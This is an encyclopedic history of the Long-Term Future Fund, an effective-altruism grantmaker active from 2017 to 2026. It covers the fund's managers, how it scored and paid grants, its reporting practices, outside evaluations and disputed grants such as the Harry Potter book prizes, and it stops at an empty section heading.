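# The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

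## What the fund was and who ran it

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations from the public and gave them out in small grants, mostly to people trying to prevent a global catastrophe, increasingly one caused by artificial intelligence. It opened in February 2017 and closed in August 2026. EA Funds, the organisation that ran it alongside three other donor funds, counted more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

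The fund grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its purpose came from longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do, because most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, which are events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

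The managers did not expect every donor to share these views, and they listed reasons to give elsewhere in their description of the fund, reproduced in Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*. Some people believe that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, so there is no moral good in bringing future people into existence. Others doubt that anyone can tell whether a project helps. The managers conceded this second point almost entirely, saying that even if a grantee published good research or won public support, there would be no robust way of knowing whether the long-term future had improved.

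### Donors, managers and a host

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, set up the funds to spare donors the work of comparing charities. Under the plan in CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds*, donors would pick a cause (global health, animal welfare, the long-run future or the movement itself), and a manager who followed that field would pick the recipients. Vaughan's *EA Funds beta launch* (2017) presented the scheme to the community as a three-month trial.

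Formally, the managers only recommended grants. The LTFF was never a separate legal entity, so donations to it went to the charity that hosted it, which could spend the money only through that fund. The charity's staff checked each recommendation for legal and other problems, then paid the grantee.

From 2017 to 2020, EA Funds and CEA were one project within a charity that was also called CEA until it took the name Effective Ventures in 2022. EA Funds became a separate project in 2020 but stayed within the same legal entity. In 2023, Linchuan (Linch) Zhang, one of the LTFF's managers, said that EA Funds raised its own money, set its own strategy and did its own hiring, while Effective Ventures supplied payroll, accounting and lawyers, and charged for paying out the grants. A reader objected that the board of Effective Ventures could still dismiss the whole team. Zhang agreed, but was unsure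 how much the power mattered if the board didn't use it.

Effective Ventures then began to wind itself down, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* announced that the two projects would leave as one organisation, with a target date of 1 July 2025. EA Funds could hardly have operated alone, because it had an eight-figure turnover and made grants in many countries with only two full-time employees. The announcement acknowledged that grantmakers inside CEA might favour CEA's interests, and that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get funding. By the time the LTFF closed, it was part of CEA.

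### From one manager to a committee

Nick Beckstead ran the fund by himself at first. He was also a program officer at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, and a trustee of CEA. In the fund's first year he made a single grant, of about $14,000, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists researchers in the field. Donations kept arriving, some in cryptocurrency.

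Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, had been complaining about the delay since January 2018. In July one of them wrote that more than $1 million was sitting idle, that CEA had repeatedly promised updates that never came, and that donors should stop giving until somebody produced a plan. The complaint was also about what donors had been led to expect. CEA's page recommended the fund to people who liked to back new organisations, but Beckstead had written in April that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects and expected to make grants about once a year, largely to organisations he already knew.

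Beckstead lacked the time to vet newcomers, and he thought a badly vetted project could do harm, for instance by continuing after it had failed and keeping a better one from taking its place. Open Philanthropy's much larger budget could also cover most of the grants he wanted to make. This last reason explains the idle money better than neglect does, but it also left donors wondering what their fund was for. In his reply, Beckstead agreed that a qualified manager with more time would probably be preferable.

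By then he had already recommended grants that would use up the balance. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists four grants from the LTFF, all to established organisations, totalling about $917,000. More than half, $488,994, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, received $174,021, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours received $91,450. The remaining $162,537 went to CEA, the fund's host.

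That autumn the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replaced Beckstead with a committee. In *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, CEA argued that several managers would together put in more hours, know more potential grantees and have more capacity to explain their decisions in writing. The committee would make grants every November, February and June. Matt Fallshaw, a technology entrepreneur who had helped to build the first version of the forum, chaired it. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. When a commenter remarked that the community had foreseen the old problems long before, CEA acknowledged that donor feedback had largely inspired the change.

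According to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), the new committee gave $95,500 of the $120,000 available to four grantees and left the rest unspent because it had no time to examine many of the applications that looked promising. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) announced that Fallshaw, the committee's first chair, was leaving and that Wage would succeed him. A colleague recalled that Fallshaw had cited his other commitments, and thought the fund had taken more of Fallshaw's time than he expected.

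Under Wage the LTFF was still small, receiving around 50 applications a round and giving away about $1.35 million a year. In December 2020 its managers were Wage, Toner, Habryka, Asya Bergal and the AI researcher Adam Gleave, all volunteers (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020).

Bergal joined in June 2020 and became chair in February 2021, when Wage left. Her team came from a private search. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021) reported that EA Funds asked its existing managers and advisers to nominate candidates for three of its funds. Sixty-six new people applied and took work tests, and the assessors marked most of the tests without knowing who had written them. Managers would now serve two-year terms.

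In the discussion of *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, readers asked why there had been no open call. EA Funds replied that it needed people whose judgement it could already vouch for, and that candidates recommended to it directly had done much better on the tests than those who came through other applicants or community members. Both groups had come through somebody's network, so the comparison cannot show how people outside those networks would have done.

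Bergal also brought in guest managers, who served briefly under supervision. *May 2021* (EA Funds, 2021) names the first three as Daniel Eth, Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen, and *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) notes that Luisa Rodriguez followed that summer. The fund needed the help as its grantmaking grew. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) reports 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and 263 worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Roughly a quarter of all the money the LTFF ever gave went out in that one year. Much of the extra work came from a switch to rolling applications, and decisions slowed.

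In August 2023, EA Funds announced that Bergal, who by then also worked at Open Philanthropy, planned to step down in October. The fund advertised for its first full-time chair, at a salary of $120,000 to $240,000. Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, took charge temporarily but stayed on. More than two years later, a reader asked on the forum whether anyone had got the job, and Parikh announced the closure in 2026.

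The final line-up is less certain. In 2026 the EA Funds team page still listed Habryka, Zhang, Parikh and Eth, along with Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy. But the page also still used Open Philanthropy's old name, so it may have been out of date.

| Period | Who led the fund | Other managers |
|---|---|---|
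| February 2017 to autumn 2018 | Nick Beckstead, sole manager | None |
| Autumn 2018 to mid-2019 | Matt Fallshaw | Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu |
| Mid-2019 to February 2021 | Matt Wage | Toner, Habryka; Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal from 2020 |
| February 2021 to about October 2023 | Asya Bergal | Habryka; for part of the time Gleave, Evan Hubinger, Becca Kagan and Linchuan Zhang; guest managers |
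| About October 2023 to August 2026 | Caleb Parikh, at first as a stopgap | Habryka, Zhang; later Daniel Eth, Lawrence Chan and Thomas Larsen, among others |

### Why the managers had other jobs

Hardly anyone ran the LTFF as their main job. Bergal said the normal commitment was three to ten hours a week and suspected it was falling. In 2023, EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee, Parikh. The early managers were unpaid. By 2025, most of the people choosing grants across the four funds were part-time contractors.

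The people Bergal wanted generally preferred to do their own work, which is why so many left. She had tried hiring people she thought were weaker, but found that this made more work for her, because she could not rely on their summaries and felt she had to read the applications herself.

But the managers also saw drawbacks in full-time grantmaking. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh argued that full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical research, so they rarely acquire the deep understanding needed to back ideas that others overlook or look down on. He added that past commitments make it hard for them to change course quickly. The LTFF therefore relied on people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work it wanted to fund.

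In 2021, for example, the fund made a grant to Adam Shimi, a computer scientist moving into AI safety, who had asked for $60,000 to do a year of independent research. Hubinger was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week, so he knew the work first-hand but took no part in the final discussion or the vote.

A former manager, commenting on Bergal's post, thought the arrangement had done damage. With so few hours and so little support, the former manager said, managers relied on people they knew, and applicants from outside the movement's social circles were much less likely to get money. New organisations with large budgets took too long to assess, so the fund tended to support individuals. The former manager wanted EA Funds to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal was also "not sold" on having people who were doing good work in the field take on grantmaking as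 well. She added that nobody on the fund really managed anybody else, which made it hard to count on regular hours or keep to deadlines.

Nobody tested the two kinds of manager against each other. Parikh was arguing about rare, unusual ideas, while his critics were thinking of ordinary applications, so they could all be right. But Parikh granted that dedicated staff are better at handling large numbers of small grants. Small grants were most of what the LTFF did, so the critics seem to have the stronger case about the everyday running of the fund.

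### From the long-term future to AI

The LTFF's formal scope covered anything that might improve the long-term future, but the 2018 committee already expected to favour work on existential risks, especially AI. About 15 of the 27 grants in the spring 2021 round concerned AI, judging by their short descriptions. The others covered a wide range of work, including $135,000 for a group doing academic legal research with future generations in mind, $18,000 towards a doctorate on modelling viral pandemics, and $15,000 for a summer programme on applied rationality.

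That year a forum user said it had been bothering them that the fund presented itself as broad when its managers and grants leaned so heavily towards AI. EA Funds had said openly that the managers' expertise lay mainly in AI and big-picture strategy, and that it would take outside advice on other subjects. It preferred not to appoint specialists in those subjects, saying that each attracted relatively few applications. Having a panel made up largely of AI people may have been one reason for that.

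The managers never quite settled the fund's scope. Zhang, Parikh and Bergal, writing under their forum names, admitted to "significant strategic confusion" in *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Linch, calebp and abergal, 2023). They disagreed over how longtermist the LTFF should be, and over whether to concentrate on AI or keep funding work on other dangers such as engineered pandemics. In 2026 Parikh wrote that the remit was broadly longtermist and that the fund had mostly been about AI risk for some years.

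In December 2023 the LTFF team launched the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund for donors who cared only about AI. It would pay for technical safety research, policy work, and training for people entering either field. ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023) explains that the fund was opening before everything was ready so that Americans could give before the tax year ended, and it points to the LTFF's track record. The examples in ARM Fund's *Grants* are AI grants that the team had recommended for the LTFF, including $300,000 for the second run of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors.

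The two funds were only partly separate. They had roughly the same staff, and some applicants would apply to both. The ARM Fund told its donors that a gift to it would probably free up some of the LTFF's money, which could then go to biosecurity or another cause. The ARM Fund, the newer of the two, stayed open when the LTFF closed, and some LTFF managers planned to keep making grants through it.

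## How applications were judged

Anyone could apply to the LTFF through an online form, without an introduction, but more than half of the applicants probably already had some tie to effective altruism. Parikh looked at about 200 applications and estimated that 50 to 60% came from people who had heard of the fund through the movement (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*).

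The managers rejected some applications after a brief look. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that they rejected 153 of 825 this way over 11 months. Every other application went to one manager, the "principal investigator", who weighed its likely benefits, possible harms and cost. That manager might interview the applicant, read earlier work, contact referees or consult an expert. For a $17,000 grant to study the security of new biotechnology, Zhang asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion, then checked the academic's reasoning with a researcher outside academia. Both favoured the grant, but Zhang was uneasy about relying on them so heavily.

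Managers often had to rely on other people's judgment on technical subjects. In 2020 Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, who was working on a mathematical theory of how to make advanced AI safe. He admitted in the EA Funds report on that round that he did not fully understand her research plan. He based his recommendation on strong references from other researchers and on her comments on their work.

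The fund guessed that its managers made explicit cost-benefit estimates for only 5 to 20% of grants. In one such estimate, from 2021, Gleave considered topping up the stipend of Sören Mindermann, a doctoral student in machine learning. He estimated that $20,000 a year would let a student work two to eight more hours a week, at $50 to $200 per extra hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time and would just about pay $100, but he leaned against paying $200. A candidate's record could raise or lower these amounts fourfold, he said, so the calculation still depended mostly on what he thought of the student.

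### Scores and votes

The early committee made its April 2019 recommendations through "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion". The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes a later, more mechanical procedure. The principal investigator scored the application from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above the funding bar.

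Averaging scores can give a different result from a majority vote. If the bar is 2.5 and three managers give scores of 5, 2 and 2, the average is 3, so the grant is approved even though two of the three scored it below the bar. With three scores of 2.4, it would be rejected.

As a rule of thumb, the managers leaned towards funding an application when one of them was very excited about it and the others were neutral. They thought one manager's strong enthusiasm was a better guide to a rare big success than mild agreement among them all. For example, they voted to approve a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people entering AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two other managers examined it closely and were not convinced, and some worried that poor websites would put newcomers off the field.

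Most applications never got that much discussion. In September 2023 Habryka said that in the vast majority of cases a single manager evaluated the grant and the chair then gave it a quick check. Asked the same week how many people rated each application, Zhang said two or three, which roughly matches Habryka's account if the chair counts as the second rater. The average rating was therefore often based on very few opinions, though Daniel Eth added that more managers weighed in when a grant was large, risky or close to the bar.

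The scores were also rough. Managers mainly wanted to judge whether an application would clear the bar, so they took little care over the exact number when that was obvious. A grant that scored 4 was not necessarily twice as valuable as one that scored 2.

In 2020, the fund took more care over its first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a doctoral student in AI safety. All the managers agreed to it, and none had a conflict of interest. Because donors could not judge the recipient themselves, the fund also asked Rohin Shah, a safety researcher with no connection to it, for a review.

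Conflicts of interest were hard to avoid in such a small field. While the fund was drafting its policy on them, one manager favoured disclosing ties openly but was reluctant to make people step aside too often. Hubinger, who was Adam Shimi's mentor, stepped aside when the fund considered Shimi's $60,000 grant, and the fund said so in its public report. Gleave, who evaluated the application, set a high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it hard to work well alone. He was more hopeful about Shimi partly because Hubinger's weekly mentoring would keep the work accountable, so Hubinger's support helped the application even though he had stepped aside.

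### From approval to payment

Approved grants then went to the host charity for its checks. The managers followed much the same steps at the ARM Fund, and *Our grantmaking process* describes the final ones. Reviewers check points outside the managers' expertise, especially charity law, and the applicant then signs the paperwork. Almost every approved application passes this review.

Some of CEA's influence as host came before anyone had scored an application, so the high pass rate understates it. In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Parikh wrote that over time he had adjusted what he was willing to consider to fit what CEA could handle. Grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics took more time and carried more legal risk, and they included many of the grants that most excited him.

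The principal investigator also reviewed the applicant's budget, and the chair and the head of EA Funds then checked the amount. According to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), managers commonly judged requests for personal pay, especially from new and unproven grantees, against about 70% of what the person would earn for similar work in industry in the same place. They paid requests close to this figure in full and considered changing those far from it, and they were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

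The reasoning was that some grantees could have earned more than $400,000 a year at AI companies, and very low pay would push them there. Paying the full industry rate would spend the money faster and might attract people who wanted a comfortable income with little supervision. Habryka, who used the same 30% discount, also thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that estimate, a stipend at 70% of an industry salary was worth only about 50 to 58% of that salary.

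The rule was hard to apply to some applicants, such as doctoral students in computer science, who earn far less than engineers. Paying them 70% of an industry salary would have looked extravagant beside what their classmates received, but paying the usual student rate would have left them worse off than other grantees whose work might be less valuable. Zhang said the managers disagreed about whether to aim for the most good per dollar, fairness among grantees or an equal sacrifice from everyone. The managers were also slower to raise a request than to cut one, so applicants who did not know the going rate could lose out by asking for too little.

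### Rolling applications

When the fund had three rounds a year, its managers could set aside a few busy weeks for each. Bergal, who credited the idea to Ozzie Gooen, let people apply at any time instead. She called this the biggest change she had pushed for as chair, and thought it had greatly increased the fund's impact because the fund now received applications for projects that could not wait for a deadline or did not fit another funder's programme. She also believed that ending compulsory public reports had brought in better applications.

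Some evidence supports her view. Bergal, who worked at both organisations, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. This was her impression rather than a count, and it covers only one other funder, but it suggests that many people applied to the LTFF and not to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Acceptance rate | Total | Average grant |
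|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | about $1.3 million | about $38,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | about $9.1 million | about $34,600 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 approved, 141 paid | 19% | $5.36 million paid | about $38,000 |

The average grant size hardly changed, so the fund grew by making more grants. It received roughly 75 applications a month in both later periods, but its acceptance rate fell by a third. The managers thought the applications were getting better, so the rate most likely fell because they raised the bar for funding when money ran short in 2023.

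Bergal and colleagues give a higher acceptance rate, 37.4%, for January 2022 to April 2023. But their monthly averages imply nearly 1,200 applications in that period, and the 327 grants the fund paid are only about 28% of that number. Their percentage presumably excludes applications that were withdrawn or still undecided.

The switch to rolling applications also had drawbacks. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal wrote that it gave the part-time managers more deadlines to track and required steadier hours from them. She had become a bottleneck because she assigned the applications and gave most of them their second look. The November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the movement, then brought in more applicants and made each decision harder. The managers also talked to each other less, and Bergal thought the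 fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for an answer. Bergal calculated a mean wait of 54 days over the fund's whole history, but called that figure very unstable. A small number of very long waits had raised it. On its website, the fund still promised a decision within eight weeks, and typically within four.

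Ryan Carey, a forum user, pointed out that broken promise in September 2023. He said that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after the deadline to find out what was happening, and that donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere. Zhang thought this was "very fair". Parikh disagreed, saying he had heard similar complaints about every other established funder in the field. An experienced fundraiser guessed that a funder that replied within a month would be faster than about 95% of foundations.

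Parikh and the fundraiser had a good case that the LTFF was not unusually slow, but Carey's main complaint was that it had given people the wrong information about when they would hear back. Someone deciding whether to turn down a job needs to know when the answer will come, even if other funders are slower. Bergal told Carey that the fund should go back to rounds if it could not hire full-time staff within a few months, but it kept rolling applications. The managers rarely gave rejected applicants feedback, though people could apply again with a stronger proposal.

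### Where the bar lay

The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, when it rose to 2.5, and it had reached 2.9 by August 2023. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the first increase would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022.

To show donors what such numbers meant, Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list a given amount of money would reach. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each part of the list, and Zhang blended them into fictional ones. The fund would give one fictional applicant, a physics doctoral student, $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety even if it had only $1 million for the next half-year. With about $5 million, which matched the 2.5 bar, it might also pay $15,000 for a Spanish translation of a series of blog posts about the importance of this century.

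Zhang also described the typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university, clearly interested and somewhat above average, with a research idea that a mentor liked but the fund's managers did not. Most such applicants would have received a grant under the old bar of 2.0 but narrowly missed one at 2.5.

By spring 2024 the bar for funding had fallen back to about its early-2023 level. That November the Long-Term Future Fund published more fictional applications that were close to the bar. One requested $105,000 for ten months' work on security standards for companies that make DNA to order. Manufacturers had already adopted the applicant's earlier recommendations. A reader complained that the fund had not said which applications passed. Donors could see from the list that a borderline application might still look strong on paper, but without the verdicts they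 could not tell exactly where the managers had set the bar.

The managers also held applicants for a second grant to a higher standard. In a question session in December 2020, they said they were willing to fund a project that would probably fail, but saw no reason to fund it again once it clearly had. Habryka and Gleave thought their quick process worked well for small grants but did not let them properly check an organisation that wanted $500,000 or more a year.

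### Why a project might have no funding

In August 2023 Zhang warned new donors about adverse selection, meaning that the projects still looking for money are disproportionately the ones other funders have turned down. Zhang argued that if a project was well known in effective altruism and still had no funding, there was a fair chance that somebody had already examined it and found a problem they could not make public.

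Zhang gave disguised examples. One academic proposed a supposedly new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said that such work was already common there. Another applicant had taken an earlier grant and produced neither results nor an explanation. In some cases the managers found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Some donors told a manager that they had backed a project because they were sure the LTFF would fund it, but the LTFF had already rejected it. Publishing its reasons for rejecting projects might have prevented this, but it could also have exposed private information and deterred good applicants.

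Someone from Manifund, a newer funder that lets chosen individuals give out money on their own judgement, replied that grantmaking is like investing in early-stage startups, where backing 99 failures is fine as long as you don't miss the one enormous success. Another reader objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can do harm, for example by paying for someone combative to represent the field in public.

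The author answered with two hypothetical cases. In the first, one of 100 projects does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest achieve nothing. Funding them all produces a net gain of 600 units, while a cautious funder might well miss the one valuable project. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding everything produces a net loss of 1,000 units and careful screening is worth the effort. The author suspected that the real world was more like the first case, but nobody in the exchange had the data to check.

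The LTFF also expected most of its grants to achieve little, so the disagreement was narrower than it sounds. The Manifund author's example of a success that had looked unpromising was Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that the startup incubator Y Combinator had turned down. The LTFF had given Manifold's founders $200,000 in 2022 on the recommendation of Zhang, who was unsure about the decision at the time. Zhang also acknowledged that caution had drawbacks. In one case, Zhang was still looking into some minor worries about an applicant when another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. As far as Zhang could tell, none of the worries came true.

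Zhang's warning is most useful when the danger is something a new funder cannot see, such as a history of dishonesty. The Manifund author doubted that the problem deserved much of Manifund's time, but said the examples had made them a little more likely to check with the LTFF first.

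## What was reported and how the grants turned out

The LTFF's managers explained their grants most fully in April 2019. After an unexpected donation of about $715,000, they had reopened applications for two weeks and recommended 23 grants. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists the 21 that the fund paid, worth $875,150 in total, and gives reasons for each, usually from the manager who liked it most.

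Habryka wrote 14 of the 23 explanations. He said that some of his grants had justifications that were easier to defend in public, but he preferred to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him. One grant went to Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to stop AI systems from having large unintended effects. Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of AI safety. He still recommended $30,000, because he liked the way Turner had taught himself the field and because researchers he trusted were excited about the work. He wrote that without their support he would probably have turned Turner down or offered less.

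The forum discussion of the April 2019 grants had more than 180 comments. One reader found the report more informative than a typical one from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its detailed research. Others attacked individual grants, sometimes rudely.

### The Harry Potter grant

One of the most disputed grants was $28,000 for printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel of about 2,000 pages in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. Mikhail Yagudin, the applicant, wanted the organisers of two mathematics olympiads for school pupils to hand it out as a prize. About 650 young people would each get a four-volume set costing up to $43.

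Habryka thought the book taught scientific and quantitative thinking in an engaging way, and that olympiad contestants were exceptionally able and still young enough to change their plans. He thought the team was the weakest part of the case for the grant, because he did not know Yagudin and had no strong reference for him. But Yagudin was working with people who had distributed the book before, and Habryka saw little that could go badly wrong.

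A critic replied that Habryka had shown no evidence that this was among the best ways to spend $28,000 on the long-term future. The critic said that books about effective altruism would be cheaper and more relevant, that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing, and that Olympiad winners could presumably reason well already. The critic also thought that newcomers who had heard that effective altruism relied on evidence and careful analysis would lose faith in it if they read about this grant. Other readers worried about the movement's reputation, or thought a parcel of about two kilograms would put people off reading.

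Habryka answered that he was not trying to recruit anyone, and that it would be wrong to press school pupils to join a movement. The organisers were willing to give the novel as a prize because they had read it and liked it, and he doubted they would do the same with a book of advocacy. On evidence, he said that grantmakers should back whatever they think will work best, even if they cannot fully convey their reasons to an outsider, and should then explain as much as they can and look for counterarguments.

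His answer dealt well with the suggestion of other books. It was less useful to a donor who wanted some evidence that the novel would change what its readers did later, because on that point he relied on his own experience of the book and of similar students.

The LTFF never paid for the books. A private donor paid for them before CEA had decided whether to approve the grant. CEA rejected the other missing grant, $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout in the movement. It first rejected the grant on legal grounds, and after the managers recommended a revised version, it rejected that because it fell outside the fund's usual scope. A private donor funded this grant too.

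Several readers feared that the hostile comments would discourage managers from explaining themselves again, but Habryka said he was happy with the reception overall. In a later round the managers did not have time for full write-ups, so EA Funds published a list with short explanations, all by Habryka.

### Why the fund reported less

As chair, Bergal stopped requiring detailed write-ups from the managers and relied on a public database of grants instead. She also allowed grantees to stay out of the public record altogether. The fund's *December 2021 grant recommendations*, which covers about $2.1 million of grants, mentions two grantees who had asked to be left out. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended was for grants it did not report publicly. At the rate the fund was then spending, that would be about $1 million a year.

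In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal wrote that the managers had more applications than they could handle. She had hoped they would keep publishing write-ups voluntarily, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. She saw a trade-off between helping the wider community learn from the fund's reasoning and making more good grants. She had always cared more about the grants and thought she had chosen correctly, though she regretted that so few reports had come out.

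Donors could no longer judge the managers' reasoning for themselves. For a typical grant, they now saw a name, an amount and a line about its purpose, but not the kind of doubts that Habryka had recorded about Turner. For unreported grants, they saw none of this. Some unreported grants may have been among the fund's better ones. Parikh said in 2024 that the most notable of the fund's few advocacy grants were private, which he thought was very unfortunate.

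### Sempere's review

Even the long reports of 2019 only explained why the managers expected a grant to do good. When a reader asked about following up on results, Habryka said that nobody on the committee had the time. He planned to review past work when grantees applied again, which he expected many to do. This would have missed anyone who did not reapply, and people whose projects had failed were probably less likely to reapply.

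Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, made the first systematic attempt to find out how the grants had turned out. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had about two years to produce something. He searched for each one on Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and the related discussion site LessWrong, and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for. He contacted hardly anyone, aiming for most of the value of a full evaluation with a fraction of the effort.

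| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the success rate at "30 to 40%", which he found disappointing at first, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that took risks on purpose. But in his own table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and the rate would be 74% if all six unclear grants had also succeeded. His estimate fits better if he meant the share of money, since the 11 successful grants received about 41% of the total.

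The unclear grants were large, taking more than a third of the money. Sempere was inclined to treat grants with no visible results as failures until he followed up on some of them and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also noticed that grantees who had done similar work before applying seemed to do much better. Grantees running conferences and workshops generally delivered what they had promised, perhaps because their plans were more concrete.

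His categories measured success against expectations, so a grant could be rated well just because nobody had expected much. The ratings also depended on his judgement. He rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow "as successful as expected", relying largely on its organiser's word because he could not read the centre's Russian website.

Sempere also had ties to the fund. He had received $41,337 from the LTFF for his own research, and the idea for the review came from Ozzie Gooen, another grantee. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He showed his assessments of individual grantees to some of the managers but published almost none of them, so readers could not check them. He withheld them partly to avoid embarrassing people who had taken a reasonable risk.

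The review is still the best public evidence on how the early grants turned out. It provides little evidence about the fund's later years, when the managers and the number of grants had changed. A success rate also can't show whether hits-based giving worked, because one enormous success could be worth more than all the other grants together.

### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give away part of their income, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 to decide whether to recommend it. The organisation's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) concludes that the LTFF attracted high-quality applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them and could use more money. Giving What We Can gave the LTFF a top rating and assigned it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. The other half went to a fund run by Longview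 Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

The evaluators criticized the managers for recording too little of their reasoning, for the uneven quality of those records, and for answering applicants slowly. They blamed both the poor records and the slow replies mainly on a shortage of staff time as applications grew. Because the evaluators could see some internal material, their criticism of the records suggests that the managers had cut back on internal documentation as well as public reports.

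The evaluation team spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) explained that a recommendation meant the team had evaluated nothing clearly better. The team had originally said it tested whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective projects, but outside reviewers objected that nobody could claim to do so. In catastrophic risk, the team had evaluated only two funds, so the LTFF's top rating meant that it was not clearly worse than Longview's.

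Townsend also pointed out that experts in this field often disagree about whether a grant is good or bad, and that he and his colleagues lacked deep expertise in it. At the time, Giving What We Can and the LTFF belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. The evaluation is useful evidence that the selection process was sensible in 2023, but it did not measure what the grants had achieved.

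A forum user later said that seeing the LTFF recommended alongside GiveWell had made the two seem equally rigorous. The evaluator, who had by then left Giving What We Can, replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good according to their own worldviews. Someone very worried about AI might reasonably choose the LTFF even if GiveWell's research was better. That is a fair defence of the recommendation, but it also means donors needed to know how much weaker the evidence for the LTFF was.

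### Successes and the question of credit

Bergal listed the grants she thought had been great, including Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research, the prediction site Manifold Markets, a tournament in which forecasters debated existential risks, the AI safety podcast AXRP, the training programme SERI MATS (later MATS), and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

Miles's grant is the easiest of these to assess. The fund gave him $39,000 in April 2019, when his videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere calculated that if the fund made such a grant every year, it would be paying about 7 cents a view. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters and probably some money from advertising, so the LTFF was only partly responsible for the videos, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He could not tell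 whether the viewers went on to do anything about AI. At least one forum user knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to the videos.

The fund's support for MATS is harder to value. It helped to pay for the second run, when the programme was still new, but nobody has shown that the run would have failed without the money. The fund also made grants to former participants. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, a 2023 appeal for the LTFF and a sister fund, mentions that many participants were applying to continue their research, with better applications than usual. If one of them later made an important discovery, the fund could count it as a success for both the MATS grant and the individual grant, although mentors, employers and other funders would also have contributed.

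In 2019 a forum user estimated that individual donors and larger funders would have missed 20 of the LTFF's 23 recommended projects, with the 20 worth $673,150 in total. But the user had simply counted every project except the three established organisations. Private donors later funded two of the 20, the Harry Potter books and Lee's work on burnout, though the donors may have learned of these projects because of the fund.

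### The video game

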